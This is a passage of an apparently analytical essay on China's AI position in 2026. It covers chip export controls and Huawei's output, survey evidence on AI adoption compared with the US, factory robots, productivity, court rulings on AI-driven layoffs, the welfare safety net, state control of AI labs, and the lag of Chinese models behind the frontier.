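Critics of the controls say the restrictions push China to build its chip industry faster than it otherwise would. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. He was defending his company's sales, but Huawei's growth gives the critics' argument some support. Huawei made about 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and is on course to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026.

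The controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. Chinese research also moved towards methods that save compute. These are correlations, and Chinese policy had encouraged open-source software long before 2022, so the controls probably strengthened an existing trend.

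Both sides can find evidence partly because different controls have different effects. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on lithography machines and HBM makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Much of Huawei's growth relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip in 2025 found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The growth therefore partly reflects gaps in the controls, and it will be harder to sustain once the stockpiles of foreign parts are gone.

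Beijing's behaviour weakens the case for selling China more chips to slow Huawei. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports, so Huawei kept much of its protected market. Export controls have clearly held China back so far, since Chinese companies still smuggle, rent and pay high prices for Nvidia chips, but they may also leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. How to weigh these effects depends largely on whether the next few years of AI progress matter more than the decade after.

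### How the chip limit and the demand limit interact

In 2026 chips appear to limit China more than money does. If Chinese companies could spend half of this year's planned $139 billion of AI investment on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $40,000 each, they would get about 1.7 million. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 4.3 million H100e, almost five times Huawei's output.

Jun Xu may still be right about demand, because a shortage of chips can hide a shortage of well-paying customers. When capacity is scarce, a developer can sell all of it even in a small market. If the H200s in Hong Kong reached the mainland, developers that now turn customers away could earn more at current prices. Others would have to cut prices to fill their new capacity, and a developer that halves its price must more than double its sales to raise revenue. The idle data centres of 2024 show that China can have more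 chips than paying work for them, although AI agents have since given customers far more to do with them.

Corvino's scenarios suggest that growing use could keep chips scarce. If the share of chips in use stayed at 20%, China would need 5 million H100e if inference doubled in a year and 11 million if it grew fivefold. Raising that share to 40% would let the same chips do twice as much work, which would reduce the number China needs without any imports.

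The chip shortage also leaves developers with less money for their next models, because without spare capacity they cannot win large business customers, who pay best. At the hypothetical growth rates used earlier, a follower with a fifth of the leaders' compute would be about 11 months behind, and one with a seventh about 13 months. If China's compute fell to a twenty-fifth of the leaders', roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, the lag would be almost two years.

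In the long run, demand also affects how many chips China can make. SMIC and the memory makers need large, steady orders to justify new factories, and Beijing's import limits force Chinese AI companies to place those orders at home. But those companies then pay more for each unit of computing, so they have less to spend on research or must raise prices for customers who already pay little. The import limits, meant to remedy the chip shortage, therefore make the demand problem worse until Chinese chips become competitive.

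## Whether AI is spreading through China's economy and raising output

China could gain from AI without the newest chips or the best models, but only if ordinary firms use it and become more productive. Commonly quoted figures on AI's spread measure four different things: access, reported use, intensity of use and productivity. If a washing-machine factory gives its engineers a chatbot, they have access to AI. If their manager says in a survey that the factory uses AI, that is reported use. The hours the engineers spend with the chatbot are one measure of intensity. Productivity rises only if the factory makes more or better washing machines with the same labour and equipment, which may never happen.

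### How many people use AI

In December 2025, 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, used generative AI, more than double the number a year earlier, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports an official estimate that the number had passed 700 million, or just over half the population, by the middle of 2026. The December count includes anyone who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months, so it does not distinguish occasional users from daily ones.

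China and the United States probably had similar rates of AI use. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) compares China's 42.8% with an American figure of 54.6% and concludes that China is behind. But the American figure covers only working-age adults, while the Chinese one covers the whole population, including infants and retirees. Among China's internet users, the share was 53.5%. Much of the Chinese use is casual. About 76% of users ask AI questions, while 10.8% generate code.

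### What firms tell surveys

The best-known figure on AI use by Chinese businesses comes from the market research company IDC, which found that the share of industrial firms using large models and AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The share using them in several parts of the business rose from 1.7% to 35%. *AI powering China's industrial evolution* (Ma, 2025) reported these numbers on 18 August 2025, so they cannot cover the full year. It gives neither the number of firms nor the question IDC asked. The Associated Press article *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes the 47.5% as the share of firms "saying" they use the technology. The NDRC, China's planning agency, cited the figure in a briefing in August 2025, and many people now treat it as an official statistic.

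A Chinese state research centre has published a much lower number, with 10.6% of larger manufacturers using large models to change how they work in the first half of 2026 (马 and 汪, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). "Larger" here means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), which includes many modest firms. IDC's number may be higher because it surveyed mostly big companies or counted small trials. The state centre has no obvious reason to play down adoption, so its number is the safer guide to how many factories use large models.

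Many more factories use AI of some kind, including older systems such as cameras that spot faulty parts. The industry ministry says over 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI, according to Yicai's *上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026).

The US Census Bureau runs the best American survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses whether each has used AI "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that before November 2025 the question covered only "producing goods or services", so older results are not comparable. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name has made little difference to the results so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every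 two weeks* shows that the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, and was 25.0% at the start of November.

Other American surveys give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, which checks whether its business customers paid for an AI product in a given month. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

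| Source | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Chinese industrial firms | Large models or agents | 47.5% (2025) |
| Chinese state research centre | Larger Chinese manufacturers | Large models | 10.6% (first half of 2026) |
| Chinese industry ministry | Larger Chinese manufacturers | Any AI | Over 30% (first half of 2026) |
| US Census Bureau | All US employers | Any AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
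| US Census Bureau | US employers with 250 or more staff | Any AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% (average of six surveys to October 2026) |
| Ramp | Its own US customers | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four rich countries | Executives say the firm actively uses AI | 69% |

The fairest comparison is between the Chinese ministry's figure and the Census Bureau's figures for medium-sized firms, since both count any kind of AI. The American share was 27.9% for firms with 50 to 99 staff and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, so Chinese manufacturers seem to use AI about as often as American firms of roughly similar size. They may be ahead of American manufacturers, because *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, ranks manufacturing in the lower half of American industries for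 AI use. However, the American figures count only AI use within a two-week period, and the ministry does not give a time limit.

Comparing figures from unrelated surveys can lead to very different conclusions about AI adoption. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) reports that 83% of Chinese firms regularly use generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. Elsewhere it gives Chinese adoption as 15%, based on a 2023 news report.

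### How much firms use it

A firm that uses AI may use it very little. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Employees also use AI at firms that aren't counted as users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025, when only 18% of firms said they used AI.

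The best evidence of how intensively China uses AI is computing use. IDC found that the business token use it tracks grew almost 20-fold in a year. Some of that growth came from AI agents, which use many tokens, so the amount of useful work did not necessarily grow as much. Sales suggest light use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that text and general-assistant services earn little in China, although consumers and businesses pay for video generation.

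Chinese firms also use AI less on production lines than the country's industrial strategy might suggest. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications* (Zhu, 2026) cites official research showing that manufacturing's share of AI applications rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, still well below the share in research and marketing. Manufacturers seem to have started using AI in their offices and design departments, much as American companies have.

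### Ordinary robots and AI-driven ones

China installs 59% of the world's new industrial robots but has no clear lead per worker. In 2025 its factories installed about 2.9 robots for every thousand manufacturing workers, compared with about 3.1 in American factories, assuming an American manufacturing workforce of 12.5 million. The Chinese workforce includes millions of people in tiny workshops, so larger Chinese factories are probably well above the national average.

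These installation totals are poor evidence about new AI models because they don't separate robots run by those models from conventional ones. A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, such as welding the same six points on every car door. Factories were buying large numbers of these robots long before ChatGPT. A robot run by a newer model can look at a bin of jumbled parts and work out how to pick one up.

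JAKA Robotics has tested a newer kind of robot in a car-headlight factory. The company says the time per bin fell from 105 seconds to 28, and setting up the robot for a new job now takes 57 days instead of 12 months (Xinhua, *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom*, 2026). The 105 seconds seems to be the robot's own earlier time, so the improvement does not show that the robot is faster than a person.

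Sales of robot hands suggest that such machines are still rare in factories. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 25,000 hands worldwide in 2026, excluding those they fit to their own robots, and expects Chinese companies to supply over 85% of them. The main buyers are humanoid-robot makers, researchers and teams collecting training data, and industrial use is still exploratory.

### What Liuzhou got for its 200 million yuan

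Liuzhou, a car-making centre in southern China, has tried to bring humanoid robots into its factories. Its government invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to help the company join local car makers' supply chains. UBTECH also benefited from land grants. *The AI Race Goes Global*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, says the Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

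That is fast for a new and complicated machine. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi report that earlier in 2025, UBTECH robots had worked as a coordinated team in a factory, using a model based on DeepSeek's R1. The Walker S2 can also change its own batteries, so it could in principle work around the clock.

The plant has finished a thousand robots, but the institute gives no figures for how many parts they have moved, how often people had to help them or how many hours of labour they have saved. The public investment comes to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) per robot. The city may get some of it back if it owns shares in a company that succeeds, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the robots are worth their cost.

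Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot would cost $46,000 with Chinese parts. The average Chinese manufacturing worker earns about $13,200 a year. At those figures, a robot that did half of one worker's job would take about seven years to pay for itself, even if it needed no repairs. One that did the full work of two people over two shifts would take less than two years. Whether the robots are a good investment therefore depends on how reliably they work, the factor with the least public evidence.

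In Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that UBTECH has made some progress but "still needs much more improvement". Robot hands are clumsier than human ones, and models trained on text are poor at judging distance and the speed of moving objects. Several other Chinese companies have also built more than a thousand humanoid robots. Chen thinks that if the technical problems are solved, the industry could face the same price cuts, overcapacity and trade disputes as solar panels and electric cars.

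### What gets in the way inside firms

Chinese firms have become more digital since Ding found them slow to adopt cloud services and data analysis. The state research centre found that 86.3% of firms had digitalised research and design, 81.4% management and 69.5% production. But business software is still a small market for AI. Companies upgrading their resource-planning systems, which track orders, stock and accounts, spent only $315.7 million on AI features in 2025, according to Chinascope's *China's AI-Enabled ERP Market Nearly Doubled in 2025*. Some firms may be building such features themselves.

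Preparing data can cost more than the software. A metal-parts factory in Qingdao saves more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) a year with an AI system that helps program its machines, and develops new orders about a week faster. But 80 people first spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings, according to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026). If all 80 worked full time at average manufacturing pay, their wages came to about 7.6 million yuan, or two and a half years of savings. A free model would have reduced that cost very little, and most small suppliers could not spare so many people.

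State-owned enterprises are keen to install AI, and state-linked organisations account for nearly a quarter of China's registered generative AI services. Because state firms prefer to keep their staff, they may find AI easiest to adopt for dangerous work. State Grid, the national electricity company, uses it to check drone photographs of power lines on the steep slopes of Mount Tai. An employee told Xinhua that the system had found 31 hazards this year and made patrols seven times as efficient. Faster inspection is a gain, but it will not lower State Grid's costs much unless the company spends less on patrols or prevents expensive failures.

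Government targets make the adoption figures less reliable. Besides the AI Plus targets for 2027 and 2030, ministries want 1,000 high-quality industrial AI agents by 2027, according to IDC. The industry ministry also counts smart factories, and lists more than 56,000 at the basic level but only 15 at the highest. The state research centre ranks provinces by adoption. At a conference in Anhui, it announced that the province ranked fifth for AI use in key manufacturing tasks and seventh for large models.

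A local official would improve their ranking far more by persuading fifty factories to buy a subscription than by helping one factory redesign its production, which might take years. This doesn't prove that officials exaggerate, but it is a good reason to trust measures of cost and output more than counts of adopters.

### Why AI has not offset the property slump

AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Building data centres and buying equipment adds to spending immediately, while using AI can make firms more productive later. Most of the debate about AI and China's property slump concerns the spending.

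Lu Ting, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, argues that AI spending is too small to fill the gap. Ji's *As China's economy lumbers amid property crisis* reports that Lu puts it at a little over 1 trillion yuan a year, far below property investment in the 2010s. As a share of the economy, China invests about a third as much in AI as the United States does. Lu also says that China cannot simply spend more, because other countries will not sell it the chips.

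AI is adding about 0.3 percentage points to China's growth this year, according to the summary published with *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026), a Caixin commentary based on Lu's analysis. Property has shrunk from a peak of 14.5% of GDP to about 6% over five years, an average loss of about 1.7 points a year, or more than five times what AI adds. The comparison is crude because property's share also falls when other industries grow, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

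Imports reduce the effect further. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports, so when a Chinese company spends $100 million on foreign servers, both rise by $100 million and GDP does not change. AI-related exports, especially chips and servers, were 79.1% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because prices had soared. China also pays those high prices when it imports advanced chips.

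AI investment is also in the wrong places to replace property. House building employed people in almost every Chinese city, but more than 80% of the AI industry is in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong, according to China Daily (2026). Inland provinces get data centres, which employ few people once they are running.

Lu is convincing about AI as a short-term stimulus but says less about its eventual effect on productivity. Miao Yanliang, chief economist at the investment bank CICC, expects China's large market, broad industrial base and engineering skills to become a bigger advantage as people find more uses for AI. Still, weak demand could keep productivity gains from raising output. If a factory needs 10% fewer hours to make its washing machines but can't sell any more of them, its productivity rises and its output stays the same. Unless customers spend the money they save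 or workers find other jobs, the whole economy may produce no more than before.

### What the productivity figures show

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found that production efficiency rose by 20–30% at some Chinese manufacturers after they adopted AI, according to Xinhua. Xinhua does not say how many manufacturers there were or whether similar firms without AI also improved. Factories that agree to take part in such studies may be the ones with the best results.

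Even if the finding is accurate, the national effect could be small. It is roughly

manufacturing's share of output × share of factories using AI × share of their work affected × gain in that work.

Manufacturing is about a quarter of China's economy. If 30% of it used AI and all the work in those factories became 25% more productive, China's total output could rise by about 1.9%. If the gain applied to only a tenth of the work, as it might with a system that inspects parts, the increase would be about 0.2%, probably spread over several years.

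The American evidence is better but not very encouraging. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. The survey predates much of the recent growth in AI agents. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

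The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, although the share of firms using AI had risen by more than seven percentage points in about the same period.

AI's effect may still be too small to see, so this doesn't show that AI has failed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that firms using AI employed about 32% of American workers last winter. If all those workers used it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and worked 25% faster during that time, national productivity would rise by only 0.3%. New machinery, a change in which industries are growing, or employers cutting hours before a slowdown could easily change productivity by that much.

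China's national figures are even harder to interpret. Its statisticians publish output per worker, which rises when people leave farming. If 1% of the workforce moved from farms, where output per worker is about a third of the average, to jobs of average productivity, the national figure would rise by about 0.7% without any AI. Weak demand lowers the figure, because a factory with too few orders produces little per worker however good its equipment is.

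To isolate AI, researchers would need to follow individual firms and compare

(change in productivity at firms that adopted AI) − (change at similar firms that did not).

Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI in the first place, so comparing users with non-users would overstate its effect on productivity. China's local subsidies could allow a better test. If some cities offered vouchers earlier than others, researchers could check whether productivity rose sooner at eligible firms in those cities, as long as the government let them link subsidy records to company accounts.

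## Whether the state will accept lost jobs and independent companies

When AI makes workers more productive but customers aren't buying more, employers gain mainly by cutting staff. The Chinese government's willingness to allow these cuts affects how quickly AI spreads and how much employers will pay for it. The government also decides how freely the companies that build the models can operate.

### Why a thin safety net might slow AI

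Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work at Oxford University, thinks Beijing has begun to slow its AI rollout because it can offer so little to people who lose their jobs. In an August 2026 commentary in The Korea Times, he argues that workers accept new technology more readily when losing a job does not mean destitution. He thinks this matters even in a one-party state, which can suppress protests and faces less pressure from elections and unions than a democracy does. China's public social spending is only about 10% of GDP, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its unemployment insurance suits temporary downturns better than permanent economic change, and a relatively small share of unemployed people receive it.

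Governments have sometimes used force instead. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions while they industrialised, but they could also promise workers factory jobs and a better life. Frey doubts that China can still make that promise, because growth is slowing and AI threatens educated young people as well as factory workers. He cites a court ruling on automation and a pause in licences for driverless taxis as signs that Beijing is slowing automation. He also cites English history as evidence that welfare helps new machines spread.

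### What the Hangzhou court decided

The court case concerned a man surnamed Zhou, who checked AI models' output for a Hangzhou technology company and earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When language models took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court agreed in a decision it published in April.

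Chinese law can allow an employer to end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. The court held that such a change is usually an event like a relocation or merger, and that the company had not shown that Zhou's contract was impossible to carry out. It also found that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

The ruling makes it more expensive to replace workers with AI but does not forbid it. ChinaTalk puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan, apparently on top of the company's original offer. Together, the two sums equal about 23 months of Zhou's pay, so a company whose AI costs little to run could still save money overall after two years. Some European employers pay more. Frey notes that the German software company SAP set aside €2.2 billion when it cut about 8,000 jobs in 2024, which by one estimate was over three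 years' pay for each affected worker in Europe.

In June, a court in Guangzhou published a similar ruling in favour of a graphic designer, but the judge's explanation suggests how an employer might win. Qianlong's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) reports her view that courts must judge each case separately, and that AI could count as a major change if its effect on a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. Courts should also ask whether training or a transfer could have kept the person employed. The Guangzhou company lost partly because it could not prove that it had discussed a specific new job with the designer. A more careful employer would keep records of such talks, but arguing that AI was unforeseeable gets harder every year.

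ChinaTalk explains that a Chinese ruling does not set a precedent as an American one can, so none of these decisions binds other courts. Instead, officials publish "representative cases" to show judges, employers and the public what they want. The Hangzhou case and a Beijing arbitration case about a map-data collector are both representative cases, so they are good evidence of current policy. The Supreme People's Court also issues national interpretations of the law. But according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Labor Dispute Interpretation II* (2025), it released one on labour disputes in August 2025, before the Beijing and Hangzhou cases became public.

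Workers may also struggle to use these protections. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, argues in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Employers can also give other reasons for layoffs. The Hangzhou court noted that Zhou's employer had not cited "business downsizing or operational difficulties" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which many companies could cite in a sluggish economy.

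Large layoffs have continued. Chan and Fu (2026) report in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* that China's technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. They describe a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders.

### The robotaxi pause

Frey's other sign of a slowdown began on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police said the likely cause was a system fault. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, regulators then stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add vehicles or enter new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu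 outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Bloomberg report, and that two of Baidu's competitors said their existing services were running normally.

The pause was over before Frey's commentary appeared. Regulators completed a safety review in late June and by July had resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Even during the pause, Shenzhen passed rules that opened the way for citywide driverless taxis (Trivium China, *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). In October, the carmaker Xpeng won permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). More approvals have followed, including road-testing permits for Pony.ai, reported on 1 December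 (Monika, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, 2026).

A safety review after a mass breakdown is weak evidence that Beijing fears unemployment. An earlier freeze on robotaxi approvals fits Frey's argument better. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work, and regulators stopped approvals late that year to calm them. Regulators resumed approvals in early 2025, so even a freeze prompted by concern about jobs lasted only a few months.

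### What English poor relief can show

From 1601, English parishes had a legal duty to support poor people, including those fit to work. Frey cites the economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, who found that counties with more poor relief per person had fewer riots as the economy industrialised. He concludes that relief helped keep the factories running.

But fewer riots don't necessarily mean that machines spread faster. Britain also sent the army against the Luddites, workers who destroyed textile machinery, and made machine-breaking punishable by death, so it is hard to separate the effect of relief from that of force. Relief did not always prevent unrest either. In 1830, farm workers smashed threshing machines across southern and eastern England, where relief was comparatively generous. Mechanisation continued after Parliament made relief much harsher in 1834.

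Frey also argues that Chinese craft guilds' resistance to machines delayed the country's industrialisation by two centuries. Elvin's explanation for the abandonment of the hemp-spinning wheel is that labour was too cheap for the machine to be profitable, which would explain at least some of that delay without any resistance from workers.

### Why officials began to worry about jobs

*China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports two surveys in which Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks from AI. Job loss ranked sixth in early 2024 and second two years later, almost level with misinformation. The surveys were tiny and unscientific, as Sheehan says, but official documents changed in the same direction.

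He thinks officials' earlier calm came from experience. State-owned enterprises laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, yet China's output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people ended up much better off. Officials probably expected AI to work out the same way. Since the pandemic, though, wages have stagnated and young people have struggled to find work, so fewer people trust growth to replace the jobs they lose.

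The Wuhan protests of 2024 also made the government take job losses seriously, several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan. A taxi company had published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the complaint spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the robotaxi service by booking rides and cancelling at the last minute, but he found no record of this. Strict censorship may make officials more sensitive to such anger, because they closely monitor online complaints.

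The State Council's main response so far is its October 2026 guidelines, which set out 18 tasks, from training to early warnings of job losses (Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026)). The council wants AI introduced first in dangerous jobs and industries short of workers, and at a carefully managed pace in labour-intensive industries. It encourages companies to warn staff before deploying AI on a large scale, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) adds that local governments should adapt the measures to their own conditions.

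Local officials must therefore both promote AI and protect jobs. The AI Plus targets have percentages and dates, while the guidelines rely largely on encouragement and monitoring, so most officials will probably put adoption first until layoffs cause trouble in their own city.

Slower automation in garment factories would barely reduce AI developers' revenue, since these factories buy few language-model services. The court rulings matter more to developers because they protect office workers, whose pay largely determines how much developers could earn from AI. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow the change and gain time.

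### Whether China could afford a better cushion

Frey proposes that China build the welfare state it has long avoided. Xi Jinping has repeatedly rejected this, warning of the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Raising social spending to the OECD average would also cost more than 10% of GDP, or at least 14 trillion yuan a year. That is about 15 times what Chinese companies plan to invest in AI in 2026.

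Helping only those who lose their jobs to AI would cost far less. If AI displaced 5 million people, paying each of them 60,000 yuan a year would cost 300 billion yuan, about a third of the planned AI investment. Officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, which is often unclear, but China could reduce the hardship from lost jobs without matching European welfare spending.

The effect on jobs would also depend on how the government raised the money. Chinese employers typically contribute 16% of each worker's pay towards pensions, 6% towards medical insurance and 5–12% to a housing fund. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk that this burden pushes employers towards outsourcing, interns and AI. Raising contributions to support people who lose their jobs could therefore give companies another reason to replace workers. Paying for benefits out of general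 taxes would avoid much of that problem.

### Who bears the loss

State employees have the most protection from job loss. By some estimates, around 50 million people in China are on a government-funded payroll, and those with official posts have almost complete job security. The government also uses state-owned enterprises to create jobs for graduates. In May it told these enterprises to raise campus recruitment by more than 5 percentage points, according to *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring* (Li, 2026). That helps some young people, but it makes the enterprises less likely to buy AI that replaces office staff.

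Private employees with proper contracts can seek compensation, as Zhou did, but new graduates cannot sue over jobs that companies decide not to create. In June, nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 who wanted work could not find it, according to Michigan Public. Rulings that make staff harder to dismiss may discourage hiring, so protecting people like Zhou could make it harder for graduates to find work.

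Migrant and gig workers have the weakest benefits. China's household registration system (*hukou*) ties many public services to a person's official home, which puts hundreds of millions of migrants at a disadvantage. Language models threaten relatively few of their jobs in construction, delivery and restaurants. Cheap, reliable robots would threaten many more, and the workers who lost those jobs would have very little insurance.

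### Where China needs automation

China's workforce is shrinking, so some automation will fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. A factory that cannot find welders, for example, can install welding robots without laying anyone off. By 2050, China will have fewer than two working-age adults for every retiree, compared with more than 2.5 in the United States, according to projections in Chan and Fu's article. Factories already have trouble finding skilled workers, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the State Council's employment plan treats the growing mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs as the main problem in the job market.

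Ageing makes factory automation easier to accept politically than office automation. Labour shortages are mostly in factories, while many job seekers are graduates who want office jobs. Beijing can therefore welcome robots more easily than software that replaces junior accountants. This suits its industrial strategy, but not the AI developers that need office customers to help pay for frontier models.

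### Public opinion in China and the United States

Public hostility could slow AI more in the United States than in China. In the Stanford survey that Dan Wang cited, Chinese people were far more optimistic about AI than Americans. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, told Chan and Fu that there seemed to be "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere. But when Tencent's research institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users in September 2025, nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their professional skills.

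American opponents also have more ways to stop a project. A landowner beside a planned data centre can refuse to sell or go to court. In China, the state owns urban land and villages collectively own rural land. ChinaTalk reports that village heads often make deals without residents' real consent. A student who did research in Guizhou, a major data-centre province, found people there mostly indifferent because the technical jobs went to outsiders.

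Despite local opposition, the United States has so far built many more AI data centres than China. American companies may find it harder than Chinese ones to get permission for a data centre, but easier to cut staff once they use AI, because American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. Frey's warning applies to Americans too, since he notes that unemployment insurance reaches a shrinking share of those out of work.

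### How far companies can act independently

China's leaders showed their power over technology companies in the crackdown of 2020–22. They eased off after ChatGPT came out, and Sheehan reports that the Cyberspace Administration softened its rules for generative AI and began helping companies comply with them. The official slogan that China should give equal weight to development and security had earlier meant more attention to security, but in the 2023 rules it meant more attention to development.

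The remaining registration and political tests burden general-purpose chatbots, which users can ask about any subject, more than a model that inspects car parts. These requirements are therefore likely to hold back frontier developers more than AI in factories.

Official favour can also disappear quickly. A year or two ago, state media wrote of a "golden period" for AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. Shanghai authorities then disciplined one platform whose bots had produced sexual content harmful to minors, and in 2026 national rules limited how minors could use such products. Many democracies would want similar protection for children. For investors, the difference is that party committees supervise Chinese courts, so a company has little chance of overturning a rule it thinks unfair. American companies also faced sudden government intervention in 2026, but they can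 challenge it before independent judges.

The state also restricts individuals, such as the DeepSeek employees who reportedly handed in their passports. This may stop current researchers from leaving, but it could also persuade students abroad not to return. Dan Wang describes fear among founders, but that fear does not show how many have given up or moved away.

Investment figures are inconclusive. Singer blamed the fall in venture capital in early 2025 on lost confidence, but China was also in a property slump, and American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI took effect that January. Funding then recovered even though the party had not loosened its control over the courts or the press.

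New laboratories have flourished since the crackdown. MiniMax started in 2021, while the crackdown was still under way, DeepSeek and Moonshot followed in 2023, and investors have since put large sums into all three. Political risk has therefore not stopped talented people from starting AI companies or investors from backing them. It may still have reduced how many did so, but nobody can count the companies that founders decided not to start.

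These laboratories have also had an easier time than Alibaba did in 2020, because they were small and were building what the government wanted. If Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong, as Singer and Sheehan argue, success could make the laboratories less secure. The government's tolerance may be tested most when a laboratory's best source of income is software that lets employers cut thousands of office jobs, just as officials are trying to protect them.

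## How far behind Chinese models are, and whether a follower can keep up

Despite scarce chips, low revenue and political risk, Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best American models on sale. Other estimates of the gap are longer. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Dan Wang's Hoover Institution essay puts the American laboratories' overall lead at six to nine months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks China is six to 18 months behind (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

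### Turning a score into months

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Roughly,

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the leaders gain per month.

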